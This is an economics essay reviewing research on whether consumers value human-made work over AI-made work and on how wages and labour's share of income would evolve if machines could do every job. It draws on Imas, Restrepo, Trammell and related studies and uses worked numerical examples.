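Three more experiments help explain the result. In auctions with 274 people, barring bidders at random raised the remaining bids, but barring those who had said they wanted the shirt least had much less effect. In an anonymous online experiment, buyers made offers for a print of a painting by one of the two economists. They offered 68 cents more, on a base of $3.67, when three others might be barred instead of one, but only if they didn't think they wanted the print more than the others did. In the last experiment, with 100 people, the median offer for the print rose from $4 to $6 when 40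 of them would lose the chance to buy. About half raised their offers, a quarter didn't change them and the rest lowered them. The effect therefore seems real and seems to come from other people's frustrated desire, but the doubling was the largest of several results.

None of these experiments compared a person with a machine. A company could presumably sell a machine-made watch to a hundred people and refuse everyone else, and the buyers might enjoy owning it for the same reason. To connect exclusivity to human work, Imas needs to explain why machines would be worse at providing exclusivity.

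In newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas thinks people see anything AI makes as something it could make again, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

But he told Patel that bidders valued an AI-made print the same whether it was the only one or one of 500. The essay's 21% is more precise, and the difference matters because if AI-made things gain half as much from exclusivity as human-made ones, machines can compete for part of this market, especially if a seller finds a convincing way to prove that no second copy will appear.

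### Paying for a human maker

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, came closer to running the replacement test. They had 296 Americans design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds. Another AI model designed games too, but it got only one attempt and couldn't try out the result. The participants then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. The money went to the designer.

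The customers offered 47 cents on average for a game that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Games designed by a second group, 180 professionals including game developers and graphic designers, also drew lower offers than the AI's, but by a smaller margin. Amateurs had predicted that their games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

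Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers whether a person or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Across all the studies, which included 549 people who only bought games, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when customers weren't told and 6.0 cents when they were. That difference could easily be due to chance. Customers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them 93% of the time. It also made no difference whether their money would go to the human designer.

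This counts against a general preference for human work, but the human contribution was small. The same AI agent wrote the code for all the games, and the amateurs' instructions came to about 60 words per game. Buyers and designers never met, and most games lasted about a minute. A customer who doesn't care who wrote those 60 words could still want a human teacher for her son. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that customers might show a preference for human work if they and the makers knew each other, even if a label doesn't bring it out.

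Labels affect the value of art more. In an exercise that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made. However, human-made work gained from its label only when people saw it next to AI-labelled work. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) also found a persistent bias against creative work when its makers disclosed the use of AI. By contrast, MIT Sloan reports on a study by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague that found a bonus for human work but no penalty for AI work. If the premium for human work depends on comparison, human artists may do better as AI-made pictures become common, because buyers will have more AI work to compare theirs with.

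*Struggle Premium* (2026) describes a persistent preference for human-made art even when AI art looks about as good. It cites market studies in which consumers put a higher monetary value on human-made art after controlling for technical and aesthetic differences. Customers in the games experiment paid no more for human work, but they were buying a minute of play rather than a picture, which may explain the difference.

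The premium also depends on buyers knowing whether a human made the product. In late 2024, Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog and asked readers which ones a human had made. AI had made 26 of them, and the median reader got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who both named a favourite picture and judged whether a human had made it. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged those same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The link between favouring a picture and judging it human-made was about as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones.

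Even the readers most hostile to AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% among its greatest fans. In every opinion group, at least a third of readers chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. These readers may sincerely prefer human art, but a seller could charge them the premium for it by lying about who made the work.

Human makers need some way to prove that they did the work themselves. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI-generated work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) treats the site as early evidence that the market is splitting, but not of a lasting price premium. The paper also distinguishes a premium for human work from a Veblen effect, in which people want something more because its price is higher. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts Thorstein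 Veblen's own example of a handmade spoon that people valued above an identical machine-made one, largely because it showed that the owner was rich. Nobody has yet documented such an effect for human-made goods in markets full of AI products. Waiters and nurses need proof less than painters do, because customers can see who is doing the work.

### Cafés, chess, music and taxis

Starbucks is Imas's main example from business. Its coffee is standardised, and machines that could replace much of the staff have existed for years. The company cut workers and automated more of the process, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer.

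A robot café could also have ceramic cups and seats. More baristas could mean shorter queues, which customers would like even if they didn't care who served them. The example shows that Starbucks went too far with the automation it had, but not how much its customers would pay for a human if a machine did everything equally well. The company told Lichtenberg that it still uses AI where it helps staff serve customers, and that it expands whatever works.

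Chess is better evidence because the machines are clearly superior. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since become much stronger than any person. People still watch Magnus Carlsen play other people, even though anyone with a phone can watch two stronger programs play each other. Spectators evidently want to see what a person can do under pressure. However, chess supports few professionals, because thousands or millions of people can watch the same game.

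The evidence from music is harder to interpret. According to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), listeners prefer AI-generated songs, but their preferences shift when they learn where the songs came from. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they make up only a small share of what its users play, and many of those plays are fraudulent. This small share is weak evidence that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners seldom come across them by accident.

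For some services, the premium for a human provider is negative. A passenger who wants to make a private call, or doesn't want to chat, may pay more for a taxi without a driver. A taxi firm would then earn less by employing drivers, even if they worked for nothing. The same could happen wherever a human makes the customer feel watched or judged, such as in a shop selling medicines for embarrassing conditions.

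### A doctor's day

Most jobs contain some tasks that pass the test and others that don't. Imas's example is a doctor who fills out insurance documents, calls pharmaceutical companies and sees patients. Imas would call the job relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, and patients would pay more for a person to do those two tasks.

The table shows an invented eight-hour day. It assumes that machines do each task as well as the doctor and that the law allows them to.

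| Task | Hours now | Would patients pay less for a machine? | Hours left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance forms and records | 2.0 | No | 0 |
| Calls to pharmacies and companies | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Reading tests and choosing treatment | 2.5 | No | 0 |
| Physical examination | 1.5 | Some would | 0.5 |
| Delivering diagnoses and supporting patients | 1.5 | Yes, for serious news | 1.5 |

If six of a doctor's eight hours of work disappear, each doctor could see four times as many patients, so a clinic with the same number of patients would need a quarter of the doctors. All the doctors would keep their jobs only if patients wanted about four times as much human attention. Some patients probably would, since appointments are short and frightened people have many questions. Others, such as someone with slightly high cholesterol, might prefer a text message.

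The remaining work also needs less medical knowledge. If a machine has made the diagnosis and can answer any technical question, a nurse or a trained counsellor could talk with the patient. Imas's essay cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that when automation removes the hard parts of a job, more people can do it, employment grows and pay falls. This happened to warehouse workers when software took over inventory management. Doctors' pay could therefore fall even if patients still prefer to talk to a human.

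Counts of relational jobs need the same care. Imas says that the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but this includes all the hours they spend on paperwork. He told Lichtenberg that doctors and teachers now have jobs that are about half relational and that the rest is vulnerable to automation. If that were true of the whole group, the human part would amount to the work of about 25 million people. He expects these jobs to become more relational as machines take over the rest, which requires customers to want more of the human part than they get now. (How much of their income they would spend on it is a separate question.)

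### Would the preference last?

Someone who grew up with an AI tutor, doctor and companion might not see why a person should fill these roles. Customers have become less concerned before about who makes what they buy. Before factories, people knew the weaver who made their cloth and the baker who made their bread, and the maker's reputation was part of what they bought, whereas few people now ask who sewed their shirt.

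Imas replies that factory goods replaced handmade ones because they were so much cheaper and most households had little money to spare. He expects people to want the human element again once they are rich enough, as billionaires already do when they buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. His argument explains why a poor family in 1850 bought machine-made cloth, but it is less good at explaining why many people who could afford a tailor today still buy factory-made shirts.

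The games experiment may suggest how customers who are used to AI behave. Its first group of participants was younger than the American population, 83% of them used AI tools, and they placed no value on the human label. But the experiment didn't compare them with people who avoided AI, so it can't show that familiarity with AI removed the preference.

People often want a particular provider who knows them. Until now that provider has always been a person, but attachment could start to favour machines. A girl who has had the same AI tutor since she was five may trust it more than any teacher she has just met. If her school replaced it with an equally good human stranger, she might feel she had lost something.

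Chess is the best evidence that a preference for watching humans can last from one generation to the next. People in their twenties still watch humans play, even though machines have been better at chess for their whole lives, so nostalgia can't explain their interest. The same reasoning should apply to most sports, and perhaps to live performance, where audiences partly admire what a person has managed to do.

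Imas's argument from exclusivity also gives some reason to expect the preference to last. A desire to have what others can't is comparative, so producing more of everything doesn't satisfy it. Human attention remains scarce because an hour a therapist spends with one patient is an hour she can't spend with another. A machine can give everybody its full attention at once, which makes that attention more useful but less flattering to receive. But people may get the same feeling of superiority from other exclusive goods, such as land, paintings by dead artists or early access to a new drug.

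Demand for human carers, teachers and therapists may depend more on what people come to believe about machines. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people think art requires experience and intention, and that humans have more of both than machines do. Patients may similarly prefer a human nurse because they think she understands pain, while a machine only describes it. If people who grow up with AI come to believe that it understands them too, the premium on human care and teaching could shrink a great deal, with little effect on sport. That would hurt human employment, since care and teaching employ far more people than sport.

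## Wages when machines can do every job

Machines that could do every job would not necessarily push wages to zero, because running them would use computing capacity that could do something else. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what people would earn in that case. He assumes that engineers eventually learn to do all valuable work with computers, or with computer-controlled equipment if the work is physical, and he calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the world's compute, its computing capacity in operations per second, grows without limit.

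### What it costs to replace a person

In the model, people and compute can both do any kind of work, and each kind has its own cost in compute. Restrepo writes this cost as *α*, the compute needed to do as much as one person does in the same time. The amount of work done is then

work = people + compute ÷ *α*

If *α* is 8, a hundred people and 80 units of compute get as much done as 110 people.

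When machines can do every job, the cost of replacing a worker with machines puts a ceiling on her pay. Suppose firms can rent an AI chip for $3 an hour and need ten chips to replace a bookkeeper. No firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour for work that the chips do equally well. If better software does the job with one chip, the ceiling drops to $3, but it stays above zero as long as the chip has other uses. People earn most in the jobs where they save the most compute, so a bookkeeper who can also repair boilers would earn more by switching to that work if replacing her there would take forty chips.

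Suppose an economy has 100 people who can each do either of two jobs, growing food or repairing power lines. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of farming and repair work, so it produces nothing unless both jobs are done. Replacing a person takes 2 units of compute in farming and 8 in repairs.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage per person | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
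| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 80,000 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 1% |

With no machines, half of the 100 people farm and half do repairs. Firms first use machines for farming, where they are cheaper, and people move to repairs until all of them work there. More machines on the farms then make repairs scarce, so wages double. At 800 units of compute, a repairer costs as much as 8 units of compute. Firms begin to use machines for repairs too, and wages stop rising.

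From that point on,

output = (compute + 8 × people) ÷ 8

Once machines can do every job, they change from complements to human workers into substitutes for them. The contributions of people and machines then add together instead of multiplying each other, so a repairer is worth 8 units of compute however many machines there are. Restrepo proves that the same holds for any number of bottleneck jobs (defined below), provided that doubling all the work doubles the output.

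Labour's share in the example is 800 ÷ (compute + 800), which tends to zero as compute grows. The loss is only relative, since wages end up twice as high as they were before machines. But output has grown about 200-fold, and 99% of it goes to the owners of compute.

Wages level off here because only the amount of compute grows. Restrepo also models a case in which AI does scientific research, so that each unit of compute yields more output over time. Work that saves compute then becomes more valuable too. If compute grew by 10% a year and technology by 5%, output would grow by about 15% a year and wages by 5%. Labour's share of income would still tend to zero, even though wages kept rising.

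### The work that growth needs

Restrepo calls a kind of work a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only if the amount or price of that work does too. The work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

Machines end up doing some of every bottleneck job, and usually most of it. The number of people is fixed, so people alone can't supply an ever-growing amount of repair work, and the price of repairs would rise without limit if nobody automated them. The cost of doing repairs with compute stays bounded, because an extra unit of compute never adds more to output than the one before it. Eventually the price of repairs exceeds that cost, and firms move compute into repairs. People may keep doing repairs too, but by the last row of the table they do only about 2% of the work.

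Supplementary work can stay entirely human. If the example also included portrait painters, a machine might need 24 units of compute to match one of them. That compute would produce 3 units of output elsewhere, so nobody will automate portraits if customers never pay more than 2 for a painter's work, however rich those customers get. Painters keep their jobs because they cost less than the machines that could replace them. They can't get rich from this work, because machines would replace them if their pay rose above 3.

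Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks are feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science, decision-making and keeping order. Machines take over this work because growth depends on it. People keep some of the supplementary work, which isn't needed for growth and includes arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design and the work of judges. This is roughly the division between a machine economy and a human economy, and Restrepo reaches it without assuming that people prefer to be served by humans.

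He offers these lists only as illustrations, and food fits his definition of a bottleneck badly. People who have enough to eat won't pay ever-higher prices for more. An economy with a steady population could therefore keep growing while its farms produced the same amount of food at the same price. Farming would then be supplementary, even though everyone would starve without it. The theorem about bottlenecks doesn't guarantee that machines will take over farming, though they may well do so because they cost less than farm workers.

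### When machines learn the last task

In the table, machines could do repairs from the start, and only a shortage of compute prevented them from doing so. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition, during which wages change smoothly. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful, but software that can do the job doesn't exist yet.

Suppose the example economy reaches 80,000 units of compute before anyone can automate repairs. Output is 2,000, and each repairer earns 10, so labour still gets half of all income. When an engineer then works out how to automate repairs, output jumps to 10,100 and the wage drops to 1.

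People would thus be paid the most just before they lost their advantage over machines, which is also when firms would have the most reason to automate their remaining work. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares two firms that could each spend $10 million on automating one task. In the first, the worker has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, so the firm still has to employ her, while in the second, the task is the last one that needs a person, so the firm saves her whole wage. A truck driver, whose job is mostly one task, may therefore be at greater risk than a management consultant who uses AI for half of her work.

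Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This doesn't protect every worker, since those with one skill can lose while others gain. Restrepo notes that the result also fails if the zone would need land or other scarce inputs that the machine economy also uses. The result compares wages only with those in a world without any AI. In *Discussion*, their conference commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. The wage drop from 10 to 1 supports their doubt, even though 1 is still twice the wage before machines.

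On the day machines learn to do repairs, a unit of compute also becomes ten times as valuable, because it has a new use. The real chip market may show a mild version of this. Patel says Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since, and he thinks this is because smarter models make compute more useful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in rental prices this year at about 30%. An ordinary chip shortage would also raise rental prices, so this is only weak support for the model. As long as compute stays more expensive, the ceiling on wages is higher.

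### How close are computers to the human total?

Restrepo measures people in compute, putting a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers together at 10^21. Eight billion people then come to between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27, which is more than 99.9% of the total. This percentage is the upper limit on labour's share, so the limit has almost no effect today. For it to fall to 1%, compute would have to reach 99 times the human total, growing roughly 800,000-fold on the low estimate of the brain and 800-million-fold on the high one. Restrepo thinks compute could grow by that much and far more, because one estimate of what is possible in the long run is 10^54.

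The 10^21 figure is out of date because it comes from a count of AI chips in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, that the stock tripled that year, and that it would grow at a similar rate in 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that Epoch AI uses for such comparisons. At that rate of growth, the total would reach about 10^23 operations per second by the end of 2026, a hundred times Restrepo's figure. Compute would still need to grow about 8,000-fold to 8-million-fold, which would take about 8 to 14 years if it kept tripling every year.

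It probably can't triple for that long unless the economy starts to grow much faster. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and has been growing by about 70% annually. Eight more years of that growth would bring spending to about $70 trillion a year, more than half of what the world now produces. Better chips could reduce the bill, but Thompson and colleagues point out that improvement in ordinary processors has slowed a lot. Performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have improved faster, by around 30% a year, but they face the same physical limits.

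In any case, brain operations are a doubtful measure of what it costs to replace a worker. An employer cares how much compute the job takes, not how much the worker's brain has. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers with a tiny fraction of a brain's capacity, whereas moving around a cluttered room is easy for people and hard for machines. Replacing a plumber also takes a robot and the energy to run it. (The 8 billion include children and retired people as well, and the calculation counts everyone as if they worked around the clock.)

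Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Another improvement of that size, if it applied to all work, would more than close the 8,000-fold gap without any new chips. But they also say that many tasks currently cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, as assumed, the low estimate of the brain's computing power puts the wage ceiling at $1.50 an hour, the rent on half an H100. The high estimate puts it at $1,500, the rent on 500 of them. A ceiling of $1.50 would be a disaster for most workers in rich countries, while one of $1,500 would affect almost none of them. The estimates are therefore too far apart to show when the ceiling would start to matter, but they don't affect Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income falls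 if compute grows forever.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

People often answer worries about full automation by citing comparative advantage, a principle Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib explains it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The master still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because every hour he spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

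Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or do 2 repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the machine could write 10 reports and the person only half a report. The person should do repairs, even though the machine is five times as fast at them. As long as machine time is scarce, both sides can gain by trading repairs for reports, so a person always has something useful to do.

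Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the person's work pays. If there are enough machines for some of them to do repairs too, the two repairs she does in an hour are worth a fifth of an hour of machine time. She earns $20 an hour if machine time costs $100 an hour, and $1 if it costs $5, although her comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Cheaper machine time also lowers the price of reports and repairs, so her $1 buys as many of them as $20 did. But it buys much less food if the price of food hasn't fallen. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that nothing in the principle of comparative advantage prevents wages from falling too low to live on.

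Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not reserve any job for people. When a small country trades with a very large one, the small country may specialise completely, but the large country goes on making both goods and sets their relative price. With 80,000 units of compute against 100 people, the machines are in the large country's position, so they would do both jobs. If they left all the repairs to people, they would produce more and more food while a shortage of working power lines limited the whole economy.

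Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, is more optimistic because he thinks people and AI are imperfect substitutes. Engines were about a hundred times better than horses at every job horses did, so horses had no other job to move to. AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, in which case people can move to economics and the AI can concentrate on software. Changing jobs in this way does raise wages for a while. In the table, wages double once everyone has left farming and more machines on the farms make repairs scarce. But wages still stop rising once machines are plentiful enough to do repairs, even though machines have different costs in the two jobs, so the difference in costs delays the ceiling on wages but doesn't remove it.

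Tabarrok has a better argument in technology. A farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't, so people have shared in the gains from inventions that made horses useless. The version of Restrepo's model with scientific research supports him on this point, since wages in it keep growing. (Tabarrok himself accepts that the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises.)

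### People in processes built for machines

In many processes, a poor worker spoils everyone else's work as well as producing less, but comparative advantage accounts only for the lower output. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory in 1993, after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI by assuming that the qualities of all the tasks in a job are multiplied together.

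Automating part of a job helps workers at first. Suppose a worker spends 4 hours on each of two tasks and does each to a quality of 4, for an output of 16 (4 × 4). If a machine takes over one task at a quality of only 3, she can spend all 8 hours on the other and do it to a quality of 8, which raises output to 24 (3 × 8). Imas calls this the focus effect. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) argues from Gans and Goldfarb's paper that labour's share is unlikely to collapse. That is reasonable while machines do only part of the job, the case in which Gans and Goldfarb say labour income can rise.

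Once machines are more reliable than people, the multiplication works against human workers. Trammell pointed out to Patel that a person could then ruin the whole job as well as delay it. Suppose a product worth $1,000 goes through 20 steps, any of which can ruin it, and machines get each step right 99.9% of the time. About 98% of the products will be sound. If a person with a 95% success rate takes over one step, only about 93% will be sound, and the firm will lose an average of about $48 per product. The firm would therefore rather pay $10 for a machine to do that step than have a person do it for free.

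A firm could check the person's work, but checking costs money as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this expense can overturn comparative advantage. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, she only has to check the report. Suppose fetching the data costs $20 if she does it and $25 if AI does it, counting the AI's failed attempts. If bringing her in for that step costs another $10, the firm will leave it to the AI.

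They also find signs of this in data on what people use AI for. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other in an occupation's workflow, and AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. However, a language model worked out the order of the steps, so the data don't show how particular firms organise their work. The data also cover AI that people still supervise, whereas an otherwise fully automated process might have cheap machine inspectors that made human mistakes harmless, at least where speed didn't matter.

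These costs apply only where a person's work feeds into a machine's. A carer who looks after a patient at home doesn't slow down a chip factory. People could also produce things together in their own workshops, if they could get the land and materials. The costs would therefore tend to keep people out of the machine economy but leave them able to work outside it. The two economies would be more separate than in Restrepo's model, where a few people still repair power lines alongside the machines.

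### The human touch and other objections

Thompson and colleagues object that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. Restrepo had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't a person. On this view, the human touch just means a high *α*, and firms may still leave therapy to people because replacing them would cost too much.

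His answer is convincing for the sick child, whose parents mainly want her to recover, but much less so for sport, where the human performance is the product. For such work *α* is infinite, and his assumption that machines can do everything fails.

Thompson and colleagues don't think a preference for human providers seriously weakens his account of growth. Output can keep growing if machines do enough kinds of work and people do the rest, as long as the price of human work stays bounded. Labour's share of income would then still tend to zero. But if people spent a steady fraction of their growing incomes on human work, its price would rise without limit. Human work would then be a bottleneck that machines couldn't relieve, like repairs in the economy with 80,000 units of compute but no repair software, where labour kept half of all income. The preference could therefore stop labour's share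 from tending to zero while growth continued.

Another objection is to the assumption that doubling all the work doubles the output. A shortage of rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth however much work machines did. Restrepo's production function also covers the benefit people get from goods, so the assumption rules out both satiation and goods that people value only because others have less of them. Thompson and colleagues add that some people want to do creative work for its own sake, a desire that a fully automated economy would have to satisfy in some other way.

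They also doubt that compute will grow fast enough to make full automation worthwhile soon. They cite an estimate from a study of computer vision that people would stay cheaper than machines at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. They also suggest that tasks like ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, might need many orders of magnitude more compute. In 2025 the best AI score on that test was 16%, against 62% for the average person, but AI models have since scored well above the human average. That is a reason to distrust long forecasts that assume today's cost of doing a task with AI, though one benchmark can't show that AI will make similar progress in nursing or plumbing.

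## How much of their income people would spend on human work

Labour's share of income would stay well above zero if people kept spending a steady fraction of their growing incomes on work done by other people. There is some historical reason to expect this, because when goods became cheaper, people tended to spend the savings on services. But machines have never before competed with people for all of that spending.

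### Farms, haircuts and services

Imas points out that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today. Machinery made food cheap, and since people can eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Farming became a small part of the economy even though farms produced more than ever, and workers moved to factories and then to services. Economists call such shifts between sectors structural change.

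Part of the explanation is Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become more expensive when productivity rises elsewhere. Suppose a factory worker makes one chair an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn the same. A haircut then costs as much as a chair. Now suppose machines let the factory worker make ten chairs an hour, while the barber still gives one haircut. Barbershops have to match factory pay or lose their barbers, so a haircut now costs as much as ten chairs. If people keep buying equal numbers of both, haircuts rise from 50% to 91% of their spending.

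Imas thinks this would help workers in an automated economy, because spending and jobs would grow in the sector that resists automation. But the barber in the example gets his raise because the factory would otherwise hire him. A fully automated factory wouldn't hire him, so his pay would depend on how much customers wanted a human barber.

People also buy different things as they get richer, even if prices stay the same. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) separated this income effect from the effect of changing prices, using postwar data on agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries. Income effects explained 98% of the predicted shift between agriculture and manufacturing within countries. For the shift between services and manufacturing, income alone could explain 84% and prices alone 27%. These add up to more than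 100% because incomes and prices moved together. Even after attributing all of the overlap to prices, income still explains 73%.

Imas puts the figure at over 75%, as Comin and colleagues did in a 2019 draft. In the abstract of the 2021 published version, Comin and colleagues say only that income effects account for "the bulk" of the shifts. All these figures describe changes the model predicts, and it predicts employment less well in services than in agriculture.

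The household data show the same pattern. An average American household with 10% more to spend would spend about 12% more on services, 8% more on manufactured goods and 4% more on agricultural products. For the Netherlands, the cross-country estimates imply that the same increase would raise spending on services by only 10.4%, so services' share of spending would grow slowly.

"Services" is a much broader category than human work, since it includes phone contracts and would include a ride in a driverless taxi. People bought most services from other people because no machine could provide them. Similarly, in Struck and Velic's model (*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, 2019), labour's share is large because demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods, which are harder to automate. Under full automation, machines could produce any good, so this explanation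 would no longer apply. The findings about income are therefore good evidence that people will want different things as they get richer, but much weaker evidence that they will want humans to provide those things.

### What Imas claims

Imas expects cheap automated goods to shift spending and jobs in rich countries towards the relational sector, where customers value the human provider. He expects this sector to be big enough to keep labour a substantial part of the economy, but he does not claim that labour's total share of income will rise or even stay where it is. He is more worried about developing countries, which have grown by making goods for rich countries, because machines could soon make those goods instead.

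He supports this with the Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022. The richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories are crude measures of spending on human work, because a restaurant bill also pays for ingredients, rent and equipment. If the restaurant replaced its cooks and waiters with robots, the survey would still record the bill as eating out.

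Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* measures the fraction of spending on each of 362 goods that goes to workers, including those further up the supply chain. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Economic growth should therefore have raised labour's share of income, but in America that share fell. According to Hubmer, technology made capital more useful, and this outweighed the effect of rising incomes.

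Imas and Trammell both cite this result. Imas thinks it shows that demand for labour-intensive services can grow while labour's total share shrinks. Trammell thinks it shows that new technology can outweigh rich people's taste for human work, and he expects that to continue. Hubmer's data don't show which of them is right, since a good may be labour-intensive only because nobody has automated it yet.

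### How a weak preference could take nearly all spending

Trammell doubts that labour's share will stay high, but he has also given the clearest explanation of how it could. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, people consume an amount *K* of machine-made goods and an amount *L* of human work, and their wellbeing is

utility = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where e is about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing, and human work at most 1. Nobody needs human work to live well, and even the first bit of it is never very valuable. Suppose that *L* stays at 1 per person, because the amount of human work can't grow faster than the number of people, while machines produce more and more.

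People get the most from their money when the last dollar they spend on each thing does them equal good. Prices therefore end up proportional to the benefit of the last unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−1, or about 0.37, for human work. Multiplying these by the quantities gives the amounts people spend, so

labour share = 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 10K × e^−K)

The table shows what happens as machine production grows.

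| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Benefit of the last unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the last row, human work provides only about 6% of people's wellbeing but takes 99% of their spending. Similarly, people would die without water, but they spend little on it because they have so much that another litre is worth almost nothing. In the example, machine-made goods become as plentiful as tap water, but human work does not. If doubling the quantity of machine-made goods cuts the benefit of the last unit by more than half, people spend less on them in total.

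Computing seems to have behaved this way until recently. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown by a factor of trillions. Moore's law describes the long-running fall in the cost of computing. In Trammell's gloomy version, the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. The recent rise in the rent on AI chips may break that pattern.

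Human work is also a luxury in Trammell's example. If *K* is 5 per person, someone with a third of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. A person with the average budget spends 52% on human work, and one with ten times the average spends 81%.

Standard models of automation usually leave out these possibilities. Many assume that the economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or turn into machines at a constant rate. They also tend to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions. Without these assumptions, a closed loop of machines that build machines could raise labour's share of income, because it would make machine-produced goods plentiful sooner.

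### Singers in Mongolia

Trammell expects the opposite mainly because inventors keep adding to the list of things people can buy. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that herders could become better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while a song will always take a singer just as long. They predict that people will get tired of those goods and eventually spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which most people would prefer to another doubling of their herd.

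Trammell accounts for invention by changing the machine-made part of the formula to *N*(1 − e^−K/N), where *N* is the most benefit people could get from all the goods invented so far. If *N* stays at 10, increasing *K* from 10 to 100 raises labour's share from 9% to 99%. If inventors raise *N* to 100 over the same period, labour's share falls to 1% instead.

Invention has to keep up quite closely for this to work. If *K* grew a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, and *N* only tenfold, labour would still receive 89% of consumer spending. The real requirement is probably less strict, because in the formula, people tire of existing goods very suddenly. Trammell answers that if inventing became harder, it would make sense to spend more income on research, which machines would also do. Research and development has already grown from under 1% of American GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today.

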